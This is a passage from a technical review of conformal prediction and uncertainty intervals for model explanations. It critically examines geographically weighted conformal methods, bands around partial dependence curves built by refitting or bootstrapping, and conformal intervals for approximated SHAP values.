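A guarantee of long-run average coverage is weaker than a guarantee of coverage for the next case. A forecaster who gives an infinite interval on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth has 90% coverage in the long run, but the intervals are useless. More realistically, coverage could be 95% in calm periods and 70% in crises, which averages to 90% if crises take up a fifth of the time. Tibshirani and colleagues' guarantee applies to the next case but requires the right density ratio. Barber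 and colleagues' guarantee also applies to the next case but subtracts an unknown loss from the coverage. Gibbs and Candès show that coverage at a single step is close to the target on average only under extra assumptions, such as small shifts and a model that stays fixed.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, refitting the forecasting model each day on about five years of prices. Over two-year windows, coverage stayed within the range that chance would produce if each day had an independent 10% risk of a miss. With a fixed $\alpha$, coverage fell far below 90% for some stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The results also depended on the score, and coverage swung widely even for the adaptive intervals when each error was no longer divided by the predicted volatility.

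The step size is hard to choose, because small steps adapt slowly and large ones make the widths erratic. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) notes that the theory favours larger steps when conditions change more, but a user rarely knows beforehand how much they will change. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) lists four later methods that address this. Delayed outcomes are another obstacle. A flat may take months to sell, and a hospital may wait years to learn whether a patient's cancer returns. Gibbs and Candès leave this problem open.

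### Weighting by distance

For houses, location is an obvious guide to which calibration cases to trust. Lou, Luo and Meng (2024), in *GeoConformal Prediction*, give each calibration error a weight that decreases with its distance from the new house. If $d_i(u)$ is the distance from a new house at location $u$ to calibration house $i$, and $\beta$ is a decreasing function, the weights and the margin are

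$$p_i(u) = \frac{\beta(d_i(u))}{\sum_{j=1}^n \beta(d_j(u))}, \qquad \hat q(u) = \min\Big\{q : \sum_{i:\,S_i \le q} p_i(u) \ge 1-\alpha\Big\}.$$

When calibration cases are weighted by distance, a house gets a wide interval if the model predicted its neighbours badly. Researchers have also applied distance weights to intervals around spatial feature attributions.

Unlike the two weighted methods above, this formula gives no weight to the new case. If ten nearby houses share all the weight equally, the margin is the ninth smallest of their errors, which gives only 82% coverage. Omitting the new case's weight also hides a lack of data. In a second application, to temperatures in Los Angeles County, Lou and colleagues had 90 measurements a day and used nine of them for calibration. Nine cases with unequal weights are too few for a finite 90% interval under Barber and colleagues' formula, but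 GeoConformal prediction still returned finite intervals.

Lou and colleagues substitute distance for the density ratio and state that coverage is at least 90% at every location. The theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues doesn't support this claim, because a density ratio compares two populations and can't be replaced by the distance between two houses. As explained earlier, guaranteeing coverage at every location with finite intervals requires assumptions about the data. A plausible assumption here is that the distribution of errors changes gradually across the map.

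For their main test, Lou and colleagues trained boosted decision trees on house sales in the Seattle area from 2014 and 2015. The 90% GeoConformal intervals contained 93.67% of the test prices. Bootstrap intervals contained 62.67% with 10 refits, 80.00% with 500 and at most 81.00% after 2,000. The 2,000 refits took 525 seconds, while GeoConformal prediction took 0.43 seconds.

The comparison is unequal because the bootstrap intervals left out the noise in individual sale prices. Each one ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the refitted models' predictions for a house, so there is no reason to expect it to contain the sale price 90% of the time. More refits would only locate its ends more precisely. A fairer bootstrap would add a randomly chosen held-out error to each refitted prediction.

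A comparison with ordinary split conformal prediction would show more clearly whether the distance weights help. If Lou and colleagues split the houses at random, the unweighted method should also have about 90% coverage overall, so the weights can only help by making coverage more even between neighbourhoods. The 93.67% figure is also less precise than its two decimal places imply. All the reported coverage figures are multiples of 1/300, which suggests a test set of 300 houses. The standard deviation from the choice of test houses alone would then be 1.7 percentage points.

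Weighting calibration cases by distance alone can be misleading where conditions change abruptly, for example where a residential street borders an industrial estate. Luo (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatial Prediction for Nonstationary Spatial Processes*, therefore weights them by both distance and feature similarity. Luo reports advantages over the original method in simulations and applied the extension to house prices and air pollution. However, stricter matching leaves fewer effective calibration cases, and tuning the weights requires separate data.

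### Climates without precedent

Ecologists use species distribution models to predict where a species can live, often under a future climate. In *Conformal Prediction quantifies the uncertainty of Species Distribution Models*, Poisot demonstrates conformal prediction on reported sightings of the Sasquatch, an ape-like creature of North American folklore. The sightings are probably of black bears, but the data resemble real species records. A logistic regression predicts presence or absence from climate variables, and each 95% prediction set contains "present", "absent", both or neither.

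Poisot applied the model and its cutoffs to climates projected for 2081–2100, without weighting. Poisot measured each future climate's novelty as its distance from the closest climate in the training data. Novelty was higher in the future than today, but no higher where the prediction became uncertain. It was highest where the model predicted that the species would remain. Citing other studies, Poisot suggests that conformal prediction may be more robust to such shifts than expected.

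The novelty results are a reason for caution, because the prediction set depends only on the model's probability, and a logistic regression can be very confident about a climate unlike any it was trained on. With density-ratio weighting, by contrast, the ratio is infinite for a climate that could not occur among the calibration cases, so a cautious user would have to put all the weight on the new case and include both answers. Poisot also used the calibration records to choose the climate variables and the presence threshold, and generated the absences artificially. Nobody can check the coverage for 2081–2100 yet, but holding out the warmest places in today's data would have been a partial test.

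Harris and Sriver (2024), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Climate Projections with Conformal Ensembles*, tested intervals for the future climate by letting one climate model's simulation stand in for the real climate. They calibrated on the simulated past and checked the intervals against the simulated future, up to 2099. Their method requires the errors to be exchangeable over time, and they report that this approximately holds for many climate variables. The test could miss real changes that no climate model simulates.

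## What could an interval around a partial dependence curve mean?

Suppose a bank plots its valuation model's average prediction against the size of the flat, and this partial dependence curve passes through 6.25 million kroner at 100 square metres. Anyone can check a prediction interval for a single flat against the price it sells for, but no sale provides a value to check the curve against. Writing "plus or minus 0.1 million" beside that point means little until the bank has decided what the range should contain.

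### Three targets for one curve

To get that point, the bank set the size of 500 flats to 100 square metres and averaged the model's predictions. The average could serve as an estimate of any of these quantities, shown with invented values:

| Target | Definition | Value at 100 m² |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the fitted model | What the method would return for this one model if computed exactly | 6.20 million |
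| Explanation averaged over retraining | The average curve over models that the same training procedure would produce from fresh samples | 6.00 million |
| Explanation of the data-generating process | What the method would return for the true relation between inputs and outcome | 6.50 million |

A range of 0.1 million either side of 6.25 million contains only the value for the fitted model. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance to the Data Generating Process*, describe the errors that separate these quantities. Let $\widehat{\mathrm{pd}}_{\hat f}$ be the computed curve, $\mathrm{pd}_{\hat f}$ the exact curve of the fitted model, and $\mathrm{pd}_{f^*}$ the curve of the true relation $f^*$. At any one size,

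$$\widehat{\mathrm{pd}}_{\hat f}-\mathrm{pd}_{f^*} = \underbrace{(\widehat{\mathrm{pd}}_{\hat f}-\mathrm{pd}_{\hat f})}_{\text{sample of flats}} + \underbrace{(\mathrm{pd}_{\hat f}-\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{pd}_{\hat f}])}_{\text{training data}} + \underbrace{(\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{pd}_{\hat f}]-\mathrm{pd}_{f^*})}_{\text{bias}},$$

where the expectation is over retraining. In the example the errors are 0.05, 0.20 and −0.50 million, so the computed point is 0.25 million too low.

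The right target for the interval depends on what the user wants to learn. In *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) distinguish auditing a model from learning about the world, and criticize research on explanations for often conflating the two. A regulator checking how the bank's model treats large flats needs the explanation of the fitted model, because that model sets the valuations. An economist studying the housing market needs the explanation of the data-generating process, though even that describes an association that may not be causal.

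Simpler models have standard formulas for such intervals. In an example from Freiesleben and colleagues, a linear regression of pupils' maths grades on their Portuguese grades has a slope of 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. A neural network using all the recorded features cut the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its weights corresponds to that slope. A partial dependence curve can replace the slope, but it comes without an interval.

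Every target also depends on the population the method averages over. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, give the example of a model that returns 1 when two features have the same sign and 0 otherwise. Its partial dependence at a positive value of one feature is the share of cases where the other is positive. If that share rises from 50% to 75%, the curve there rises from 0.5 to 0.75, although the model hasn't changed. They also prove that, for a model with predictions between $-B$ and $B$, the curve moves by at most $2B$ times the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of the other features.

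### No answers to calibrate on

Conformal prediction needs calibration cases with known answers. Each flat sale provides one noisy price for one flat at its actual size. The partial dependence curve at 100 square metres is an average over flats that mostly have other sizes, so even a thousand sales don't provide a known curve to calibrate against.

The bank therefore has no errors to sort. To get them, it would need a collection of models, each with both a computed curve and a correct one, that are exchangeable with its own model and curve. Researchers can sometimes produce the correct curves. A fitted model's exact curve can be calculated with enough computing power, and *But Are You Sure?*, a paper on uncertainty in explanations, calibrates its intervals on simulated models. But the correct curve for the data-generating process behind real flats remains unknown.

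Lei and Wasserman point out that, without assumptions about the distribution, useful prediction bands exist but useful confidence bands for the average outcome at each input do not. The earlier argument about two nearly identical cities applies to partial dependence too. If flats of almost exactly 100 square metres cost 1 billion kroner more in one city than in the other, the true curves differ by 1 billion at that size, but hardly any data set would include such a flat. An interval for the true curve therefore needs an assumption, such as that prices change smoothly with size.

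### Averaging the prediction limits

A tempting shortcut is to use the intervals that conformal prediction already provides. At each size, the bank could average the lower limits for all 500 altered flats, and do the same for the upper limits. When every interval has the same margin $\hat q$, this gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big(\hat f\big(x, x_C^{(i)}\big) \pm \hat q\Big) = \widehat{\mathrm{pd}}_{\hat f}(x) \pm \hat q.$$

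The result is the original curve plus and minus one fixed number, $\hat q$. With the 19 calibration flats from earlier, the band would extend 620,000 kroner either side of the curve at every size. It contains no information beyond the curve and $\hat q$.

Suppose the outcome is $f^*(X)$ plus standard normal noise, and the model has learned $f^*$ exactly. With a large calibration set, the 90% band is the curve ±1.645. But if the bank computes the curve over the whole population, the curve has no error, and an interval of zero width would contain the truth. More data would not narrow the band, because the noise in individual outcomes does not shrink.

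Such a band is not necessarily conservative for the average outcome, even if it is wider than a confidence band for that average, because the two bands can lie in different places. *Free Discontinuity Regression* (2023), a paper on detecting jumps in economic data, uses split conformal bands around an estimated function and correctly warns that they are for outcomes, not for the average outcome. It then argues from width alone that the conformal bands give a very conservative test, on the grounds that confidence bands for the average are always narrower.

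Suppose the model $3a+b$ from earlier, with independent standard normal features, is the true relation. A fitted model predicts exactly this, except that its predictions are too high by 3 in the 2% of cases where $a$ is above 2.05. These cases are so rare that they only raise the calibrated margin from 1.645 to 1.73. Partial dependence at $a=2.5$ sets $a$ to 2.5 in every case, so every prediction in the average is too high by 3, and so is the curve. The true curve there lies 1.27 below the bottom of the band. The prediction intervals still contain the intended 90% of all outcomes, but only 10% of those where $a$ is above 2.05.

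The shortcut would be safe if the noise were symmetric and the intervals covered more than half of the outcomes at every input. An interval that contains more than half of a symmetric distribution must contain its centre, so each interval would contain the true average at its input, and the averaged limits would enclose the true curve. However, as explained earlier, conformal prediction cannot guarantee coverage at every input.

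When outcomes are skewed, averaging the limits of prediction intervals can give a band that misses the average outcome, even if coverage is high at every input. Suppose 97% of an insurer's customers claim nothing in a year and 3% claim 100,000 kroner. The average claim is 3,000 kroner, but an interval containing only zero covers 97% of customers. A quantile model for 90% intervals would return that interval, and averaging its limits would give a band containing only zero.

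*Learn-by-Calibrating* (Thiagarajan, Venkatesh and Rajan, 2019) added averaged prediction intervals to partial dependence plots. These intervals are not conformal. One neural network makes the prediction and another learns the width of the interval, with a training objective that rewards coverage close to the stated level. The interval widths vary with the input, so the width of the band varies along the curve.

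Thiagarajan and colleagues plot insurance costs against age. The intervals at 20 are wide enough to include the expected cost at 35, and they narrow at higher ages. Thiagarajan and colleagues interpret the narrow intervals as a sign that predictions are "highly sensitive" to age there. The width is better evidence of how much costs vary among people than of how steeply the average rises. A wide interval at 20 is also no reason to doubt the rise, because a few 20-year-olds can have high costs even when the average is known precisely. Thiagarajan and colleagues tested how well the intervals covered outcomes, but not whether the averaged intervals contained a true curve. They acknowledge that the intervals cannot be tied to specific sources of uncertainty.

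No published study appears to have tested how often conformal bands around partial dependence curves contain a known curve. The case against the shortcut therefore rests on the arithmetic above, and there is no experimental evidence for the shortcut.

### Inputs unlike any calibration case

Conformal coverage applies to new cases that are exchangeable with the calibration cases, but partial dependence creates its own inputs. For example, if two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.9 and one of them is 2, the other is normally distributed around 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.44. Partial dependence at 2 instead pairs that value with every recorded value of the other feature. In about 83% of the resulting inputs, the other feature is more than two of those standard deviations from 1.8.

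The calibration errors contain little information about predictions for such inputs. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) warns that methods of this kind, including partial dependence, give significant weight to these predictions. The explanation of the data-generating process may not exist there because, as Molnar and colleagues note, the average outcome is undefined for an input that cannot occur. For example, a flat that could not be built has no average sale price.

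Averaging only over realistic values of the other features avoids the artificial inputs but changes what the curve measures. In the model $3a+b$, suppose that $b$ averages 0 overall but averages $a/2$ for any given $a$. Ordinary partial dependence at $a=2$ is 6, while the conditional version is 7, because $b$ averages 1 when $a=2$. An analyst also has to estimate which values are realistic, and Molnar and colleagues leave the uncertainty from that step out of their intervals.

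### Refitting the model

Molnar and colleagues' own method doesn't require known answers. It trains the model again on many samples and measures how much the curve changes. With $m$ refits, the centre of the band is the average curve,

$$\overline{\mathrm{pd}}(x) = \frac1m\sum_{d=1}^m \widehat{\mathrm{pd}}_{\hat f_d}(x),$$

with each curve computed on cases that its model did not train on. The estimated variance of this average is

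$$\hat V(x) = \left(\frac1m + c\right)\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{d=1}^m\Big(\widehat{\mathrm{pd}}_{\hat f_d}(x)-\overline{\mathrm{pd}}(x)\Big)^2,$$

and the band is

$$\overline{\mathrm{pd}}(x) \pm t_{1-\alpha/2,\,m-1}\sqrt{\hat V(x)},$$

where $t$ is the multiplier from the t-distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom.

The term $c$ corrects for overlapping training data. If every refit uses a fresh sample, $c$ is zero and the formula is the usual one for the variance of an average. A bank that has to resample a single data set can set $c$ to the number of test cases divided by the number of training cases. Molnar and colleagues take this correction from Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio, who devised it for estimates of model error.

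The correction makes the band much wider. Suppose the bank refits its model 15 times, each time training on 63.2% of the flats and computing the curve on the rest. Then $c$ is 0.58 and $1/m$ is 0.07. If the curves have a standard deviation of 0.1 million kroner at 100 square metres, the 95% band extends 0.17 million either side with the correction and 0.06 million without it. As the number of refits grows, the uncorrected band shrinks towards zero width, even though the bank has no new data about the market. The correction is rough because it assumes that the similarity between two refits depends only on how many training cases they share.

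Molnar and colleagues tested the bands on artificial data from one linear and one nonlinear relation, with 100 or 1,000 cases. They refitted linear models, decision trees and random forests 15 times each and repeated the experiment 10,000 times. The target was the explanation averaged over retraining, which they computed from 10,000 separate runs.

The 95% bands had about the right coverage when every refit used fresh data. Coverage was always too low with resampled data and no correction, and for linear models it was sometimes only 30% to 40%. The correction raised the coverage of the partial dependence bands for linear models to around 80% to 90%, still below 95%. For trees, the corrected bands were sometimes too wide. Molnar and colleagues recommend about 15 refits, because coverage fell with more refits.

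These figures are averages over separate points on the curve. The band contains the whole curve less often than it contains a single point.

Molnar and colleagues used 918 heart disease records to compare the curve of one random forest with the average over 15 refits. Both showed predicted risk rising strongly around age 55. The single forest's curve also had a bump around 50, which was smoother in the average, and the band was wider when it included variation between refits. A band computed from the single forest would have reflected only the choice of cases used to calculate the curve, so it can make a quirk of one training run look well established.

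For some models, a formula can replace the refitting. An explainable boosting machine adds up one learned curve per feature, so its partial dependence curves are those curves shifted up or down. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) derives large-sample confidence intervals for these curves and distinguishes them from prediction intervals for outcomes. It also defines a reproduction interval, meant to contain the result from a new model trained on independent data. This interval is $\sqrt2$ times as wide as the confidence interval, because it accounts for equal variation in the original and new models.

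### When every refit makes the same mistake

Refitting measures how much models differ from one another. To turn the band into one for the data-generating process, Molnar and colleagues assume an unbiased learner, meaning that the average prediction over retraining equals the true average outcome at every input. Swapping the order of the averages then gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{pd}_{\hat f}(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{X_C}\big[\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x,X_C)]\big] = \mathbb{E}_{X_C}\big[f^*(x,X_C)\big] = \mathrm{pd}_{f^*}(x).$$

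The assumption has to hold at the artificial inputs as well, since the average includes them.

In a second simulation, Molnar and colleagues calculated the true curve and reported almost perfect coverage for their resampled bands. One of the models was a linear regression of the correct form, which is unbiased. Bands based only on the uncertainty in that regression's coefficients had coverage of about 35%, because they left out the variation from averaging over a limited sample of cases. However, many machine-learning models are biased by design, for example through regularization.

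Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, measured how large this bias can be. In one of their simulations, the true relation is $x_1 + x_2^2/2 + x_1x_2$, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9. The true partial dependence of $x_1$ is a straight line with a slope of 1. They drew 10,000 cases, trained on 80% of them, computed the curve on the rest, and repeated this 30 times. These are the results for $x_1$ with tuned models, with each curve compared with the true curve of its own kind:

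| Model and method | Typical bias | Standard deviation between repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, partial dependence | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Additive spline model, partial dependence | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Boosted trees, accumulated local effects | 0.05 | 0.05 |

For the boosted trees, a 95% band based on the variation between repetitions would extend only about 0.13 either side of the average partial dependence curve. That curve is typically off by 0.42, so the band would miss the true curve at many points. The spline model does better because its form, with a term for each feature and each pair of features, matches the true relation. Accumulated local effects have much less bias with the same kind of trees, which suggests that the bias in partial dependence comes largely from the artificial inputs. These can fall in regions without training data, where trees cannot extend a trend.

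More data can make the band contain the true curve less often. For the boosted trees, going from 1,250 cases to 10,000 reduced the standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.06, but the bias only fell from 0.54 to 0.42. The band would therefore narrow faster than the bias shrinks.

Heiß and colleagues also found that computing the curve on the same cases that trained the model, which analysts often worry about, adds negligible bias. For the boosted trees in the table, the bias was 0.41 on training cases and 0.42 on held-out ones. Averaging curves from five-fold cross-validation mainly reduced the variance, by nearly half for one deliberately overfitted model.

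Comparing different kinds of models can reveal some biases that refitting one kind cannot. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) uses software that automatically tries many kinds of models, then builds a band from all those whose performance is within a small tolerance of the best one's. Its "coverage rate" is the share of the best model's curve that lies inside the band. This measures agreement among models, and could be 100% even if all of them made the same mistake.

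### Refitting with missing data

Real data sets have gaps, which analysts often fill with estimated values before training. Golchian and Wright examined how this affects refitting bands in a December 2025 study. They simulated data sets of 1,000 cases, deleted 10%, 20% or 40% of the values, and filled the gaps in several ways. They refitted linear models and boosted trees up to 20 times and computed corrected and uncorrected 95% intervals for partial dependence, permutation importance and the average size of SHAP values. The intervals were meant to contain the explanation averaged over retraining on complete data.

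Single imputation fills each gap once and treats the result as real data. The simplest form inserts the feature's average, while a more sophisticated one, MissForest, predicts the missing value with random forests. Multiple imputation fills the gaps several times with different plausible values. It then combines the results with a rule that Donald Rubin developed. If $\bar W$ is the average variance within the $M$ completed data sets and $B$ the variance between their results, the total variance is

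$$T = \bar W + \left(1+\frac1M\right)B.$$

The term with $B$ represents uncertainty about the missing values, and single imputation leaves it out.

Single imputation generally gave poor coverage, especially when it replaced missing values with averages. Multiple imputation gave coverage close to 95% in most cases, though the best version depended on whether the true relation was linear. Its coverage was sometimes better than that of the complete data. Golchian and Wright attribute this to two offsetting errors, because their multiple imputation overestimated the variance and resampling underestimated it, and they warn that the errors may not cancel in practice. The formula for the nonlinear test is also unclear, because it contains $\sqrt{1-X_2}$, which has no real value for about 16% of $X_2$ values under the normal distribution they describe.

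Golchian and Wright also deleted 40% of the values from a data set of 1,599 Portuguese red wines. Predicted quality rose with alcohol content up to about 12%. Filling the gaps with averages flattened the curve at high alcohol levels and made the band narrower than with complete data, so losing information made the result look more certain. Multiple imputation mostly gave a wider band and a curve close to the original. It takes more computing time, since 40 imputations with 15 refits each require 600 models.

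### Bootstrapping accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects avoid most artificial inputs, but their intervals can also have different targets. *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques* (Okoli, 2024) compares two bootstraps for these intervals. The data-only bootstrap keeps the fitted model and recomputes the curve on resampled cases, so its band shows uncertainty in the explanation of that model. The model bootstrap also retrains the model on every resampled data set, so its band includes the variation between training runs.

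Both are complicated by the way software computes an accumulated local effects curve, in bins along the feature's range that usually hold equal numbers of cases. Each resampled data set would have slightly different bins, so the curves could not be averaged point by point. Okoli sets the bins using the full data set and keeps them for every resample. Small data sets remain a problem, because each bin has few cases. Heiß and colleagues show that, with $K$ equally filled bins and $n$ cases, part of the variance grows in proportion to $K/n$, while the corresponding variance for partial dependence depends only on $1/n$.

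Okoli's model bootstrap sets the interval's limits from the spread of the individual refitted curves, not from the estimated error of their average. The interval's width therefore does not shrink to zero as refits are added, and it needs no correction like the one Molnar and colleagues use.

Okoli applied the data-only bootstrap to a random forest that predicts diamond prices, and the 100 resampled curves were very similar to the original. For a much smaller data set, the average maths scores of 160 schools, Okoli bootstrapped an additive model with and without retraining. The data-only bands were mostly narrow, and retraining made them much wider. Okoli then compared the bands with the range that contained the effects of 95% of random features. With retraining, the bands for the share of female pupils and for a measure of discrimination overlapped this range everywhere, so the data did not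 support any effect of either. The data-only bands therefore left out a large source of variation, but we cannot tell whether the wider bands are wide enough, because the true curves for these schools are unknown.

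## Can it bound the error in an explanation of the fitted model?

Anyone who can run a model can compute how a flat's features contribute to its predicted price, whereas no sale reveals the true partial dependence curve of a housing market. An analyst who wants intervals for SHAP values can therefore compute them for every calibration flat from the model alone, then follow the same four steps of split conformal prediction with SHAP values in place of sale prices. The calibration flats need not have been sold, because the method never uses their prices.

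A model has one partial dependence curve per feature but a separate attribution for every case, so a thousand calibration flats give a thousand attribution errors to sort.

An analyst who can compute the exact explanation for the calibration flats can usually compute it for the new flat too, which leaves no error to bound. These intervals are therefore useful mainly when the exact computation is too slow to repeat for every new case and the user uses an approximation instead.

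### Imitating SHAP with a faster model

Alkhatib, Boström and colleagues (2023), in *Approximating Score-based Explanation Techniques Using Conformal Regression*, train a second model to imitate the explanation method:

1. Compute the SHAP values of a set of development cases.
2. Train a regression model to predict these values from each case's features and the original model's prediction.
3. Compute the real and the imitated values for the calibration cases, and record the absolute difference separately for each feature.
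4. For a new case, report each imitated value plus or minus the $k$-th smallest error for that feature.

If $\phi_j(x)$ is the SHAP value of feature $j$ and $\tilde\phi_j(x)$ its imitation, the scores and intervals are

$$S_{i,j} = |\phi_j(X_i)-\tilde\phi_j(X_i)|, \qquad C_j(x) = \tilde\phi_j(x) \pm \hat q_j.$$

With 99 calibration flats and a 95% target, $k$ is 95. Suppose the 95th smallest error in the amount attributed to the flat's size is 40,000 kroner, and the imitator attributes 500,000 kroner of a new valuation to size. The interval runs from 460,000 to 540,000 kroner, and at least 95% of such intervals contain the value that SHAP would return.

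Researchers had trained networks to imitate explanations before, for example for text classifiers, but without a guarantee for the individual scores.

Alkhatib and colleagues tested the method on 30 public data sets with 5 to 500 features. The models to be explained were boosted decision trees. They used TreeSHAP to compute the SHAP values, a version of SHAP for tree models that is hard to beat on speed. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, and $M$ features, TreeSHAP reduces the computation from the order of $TL2^M$ to the order of $TLD^2$. With 20 features and trees of depth 6, this replaces a factor of about a million with 36.

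One imitator was a set of boosted-tree regressors, one for each feature, with 600 trees apiece. The other was a neural network that predicted all the SHAP values at once. Alkhatib and colleagues ran each with a fixed margin per feature and with normalized scores, which widen the interval for cases that look difficult. They tried four estimates of difficulty:

- the distance from the case to the nearest class of training cases
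- its average distance to all the classes
- the original model's lack of confidence in its prediction
- an older measure that looks up the case's nearest neighbours

These are the times in seconds to explain all the test cases in four of the data sets:

| Data set | Test cases | Features | TreeSHAP | Tree imitator, fixed margins | Network imitator, fixed margins | Tree imitator, nearest neighbours |
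|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerai28.6 | 4,816 | 21 | 2.55 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 11.8 |
| Vehicle sensIT | 9,853 | 100 | 5.99 | 1.78 | 5.74 | 262 |
| Credit Card Fraud | 7,120 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 3.34 | 36.2 |
| Speed Dating | 1,257 | 500 | 0.23 | 2.02 | 0.11 | 39.3 |

With fixed margins, the tree imitator was faster than TreeSHAP on 20 of the 30 data sets, and the network imitator was faster than TreeSHAP on 25. Both differences were statistically significant. The tree imitator slows down as features are added, because each feature has its own regressor. With the confidence estimate, the network was still significantly faster than TreeSHAP, but the tree imitator was not. Neither imitator was significantly faster with either of the two distance estimates. Looking up nearest neighbours made both imitators slower than TreeSHAP on 29 data sets.

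The savings are small in absolute terms. TreeSHAP never took more than six seconds, or about 0.6 milliseconds per case, and the comparison leaves out the time to train the imitators. An imitator would be more useful for a model on which SHAP is slow, but then the development and calibration cases would be slow to explain too. If one explanation takes ten seconds, explaining 5,000 development cases and 1,000 calibration cases takes nearly 17 hours, and the imitator saves time only after about 6,000 new explanations.

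### How narrow the intervals are

Alkhatib and colleagues report the width of the 95% intervals relative to the range of each feature's SHAP values. For the tree imitator with fixed margins, the average width was between 1% and 19% of the range, depending on the data set, with a median of about 7%.

The network did far worse. Its average interval was wider than the entire range on 14 of the 30 data sets, and 25 times as wide on one about customers leaving a company. Unimportant features cause most of this excess width, because their SHAP values vary so little that even a small error is many times their range. For the ten most important features in the customer data set, the network's average width was 20% of the range.

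Unimportant features can also make the tree imitator look better than it is. On the Speed Dating data, the average width of its intervals was 2.8% of the range over all 500 features but 11.3% over the ten most important. The second figure is the relevant one for someone who reads only the top-ranked features.

The difficulty estimates made no significant difference to the average width of the intervals. For a model with two classes, the confidence estimate could hardly have had much effect on the widths. It is $1-|p-0.5|$, where $p$ is the predicted probability, so it always lies between 0.5 and 1 and can make one interval at most twice as wide as another for the same feature.

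Comparing interval widths with the full range of SHAP values is also lenient, because a single extreme case can stretch that range. A stricter comparison is with the interval an analyst could give without looking at the new case. A theorem in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (2023) provides such an interval by applying split conformal prediction to the Shapley values themselves instead of to the errors in approximating them. Suppose a feature's SHAP values run from −1 to 9, but 95% of them lie between −0.3 and 0.3. An imitator's intervals could be 0.7 wide, which is only 7% of the full range, and still be wider than the 0.6 interval an analyst could give without the imitator.

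Alkhatib and colleagues measured speed and interval width, and relied on the theorem for coverage. But they had also used the calibration cases to choose the settings of the model being explained, so these cases were not strictly exchangeable with new ones. The effect on coverage is probably small, because the choice depended on the accuracy of the model's predictions and not on the imitator's errors. They could have checked coverage by counting how many of the test cases' SHAP values fell inside the intervals.

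### A correct interval for a misleading number

These intervals contain TreeSHAP's output for one fitted model. In the earlier example, the true relation is $3a+b$, but the training sample produced the model $2.8a+1.1b$. At $a=2$, $b=1$, TreeSHAP attributes 5.6 to $a$, so an interval from 5.5 to 5.7 is correct. The explanation of the data-generating process attributes 6 to $a$, which lies outside that interval.

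A perfect imitator would have zero error on every calibration case, so its intervals would have zero width and 100% coverage. But the model it imitates could still have been trained on 50 cases, and the model's attributions could change completely with the next 50.

The intervals also depend on the explanation method's conventions, such as whether it accounts for correlation between features. If the method samples sets of features instead of computing SHAP values exactly, the calibration answers contain sampling error. The guarantee then applies to the result of another sampling run, not to the exact Shapley value.

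Each feature also has its own guarantee, which creates the same problem as calibrating forecasts cell by cell. With 95% coverage for each of ten features, all ten intervals might be correct only 50% of the time. Scoring each case by its largest scaled error would again solve this, but Alkhatib and colleagues left joint intervals to future work. A follow-up, *Estimating Quality of Approximated Shapley Values Using Conformal Prediction* (Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson, 2024), turned to a single measure of uncertainty for the entire explanation.

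A user can already partly check separately imitated SHAP values with little extra work, by comparing their sum with the prediction minus the average prediction. Exact SHAP values add up to this total, but imitated ones may not. The difference is the sum of the imitator's errors, so a large difference means the imitation is bad, although a small one could result from errors that cancel.

Coverage again holds only on average over cases, so the intervals for penthouses could be wrong much more often than the rest. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) addresses this for the Shapley values of whole modalities (kinds of input, such as images or text) by adapting the theory behind Gibbs and colleagues' guarantees for chosen groups.

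### Attributions on a map

*GeoXCP* (Lou, Luo and colleagues, 2025) brought conformal intervals for attributions into geography. *The Cartographer as Auditor* (Luo and Lou, 2026) presents an interactive website that applies the method to median income in New York City, house prices in Seattle and the Democratic share of the vote in US counties. For each data set, boosted trees predict the outcome, SHAP attributes the predictions to features, and GeoXCP adds an interval to each attribution. A user who clicks on the map sees the average size of the nearby attributions and how uncertain they are.

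In the usage example on *GeoXCP*'s download page on PyPI, the user computes intervals by supplying the fitted model's prediction function, the training and calibration inputs, the coordinates of the calibration cases, the accepted share of misses and a bandwidth. The coordinates and bandwidth suggest that GeoXCP gives more weight to calibration errors near the new case, as Lou and colleagues do in the earlier GeoConformal prediction method.

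Of the three targets, GeoXCP's intervals can only be for the explanation of the fitted model, because the user supplies no outcomes to the explainer. Suppose house prices follow different rules in two cities, but an analyst ends up with the same fitted model and the same inputs in both. GeoXCP would return the same intervals for both cities, so it can't be measuring the distance to the explanation of the data-generating process. It can't measure variation over retraining either, because it receives neither the training outcomes nor a way to refit the model. It can, however, query the model, compute SHAP values for the calibration cases and compare them with an approximation, as Alkhatib and colleagues do.

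The stated aims are broader than that. Lou and colleagues introduce GeoXCP by citing uncertainty from "the model itself and the data used to train the model". An interval computed from one fitted model cannot include the uncertainty from the training data. Luo and Lou add that, without measures of uncertainty, analysts cannot tell reliable explanations from unreliable ones. But a narrow interval shows only that the attribution is close to what SHAP would return for this model, and a model trained on other sales might reverse that attribution.

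Correlated features make this a practical problem. *Geo-SMILE* (Mohammadi and Aslansefat, 2026) cites evidence that such features can make attributions differ widely between equally accurate models. For example, large houses tend to have more rooms, so one model might attribute \$200,000 of a Seattle valuation to size and nothing to rooms, while another attributes \$100,000 to each. Each model could have a narrow, correct interval for the effect of size, and the two intervals would not overlap.

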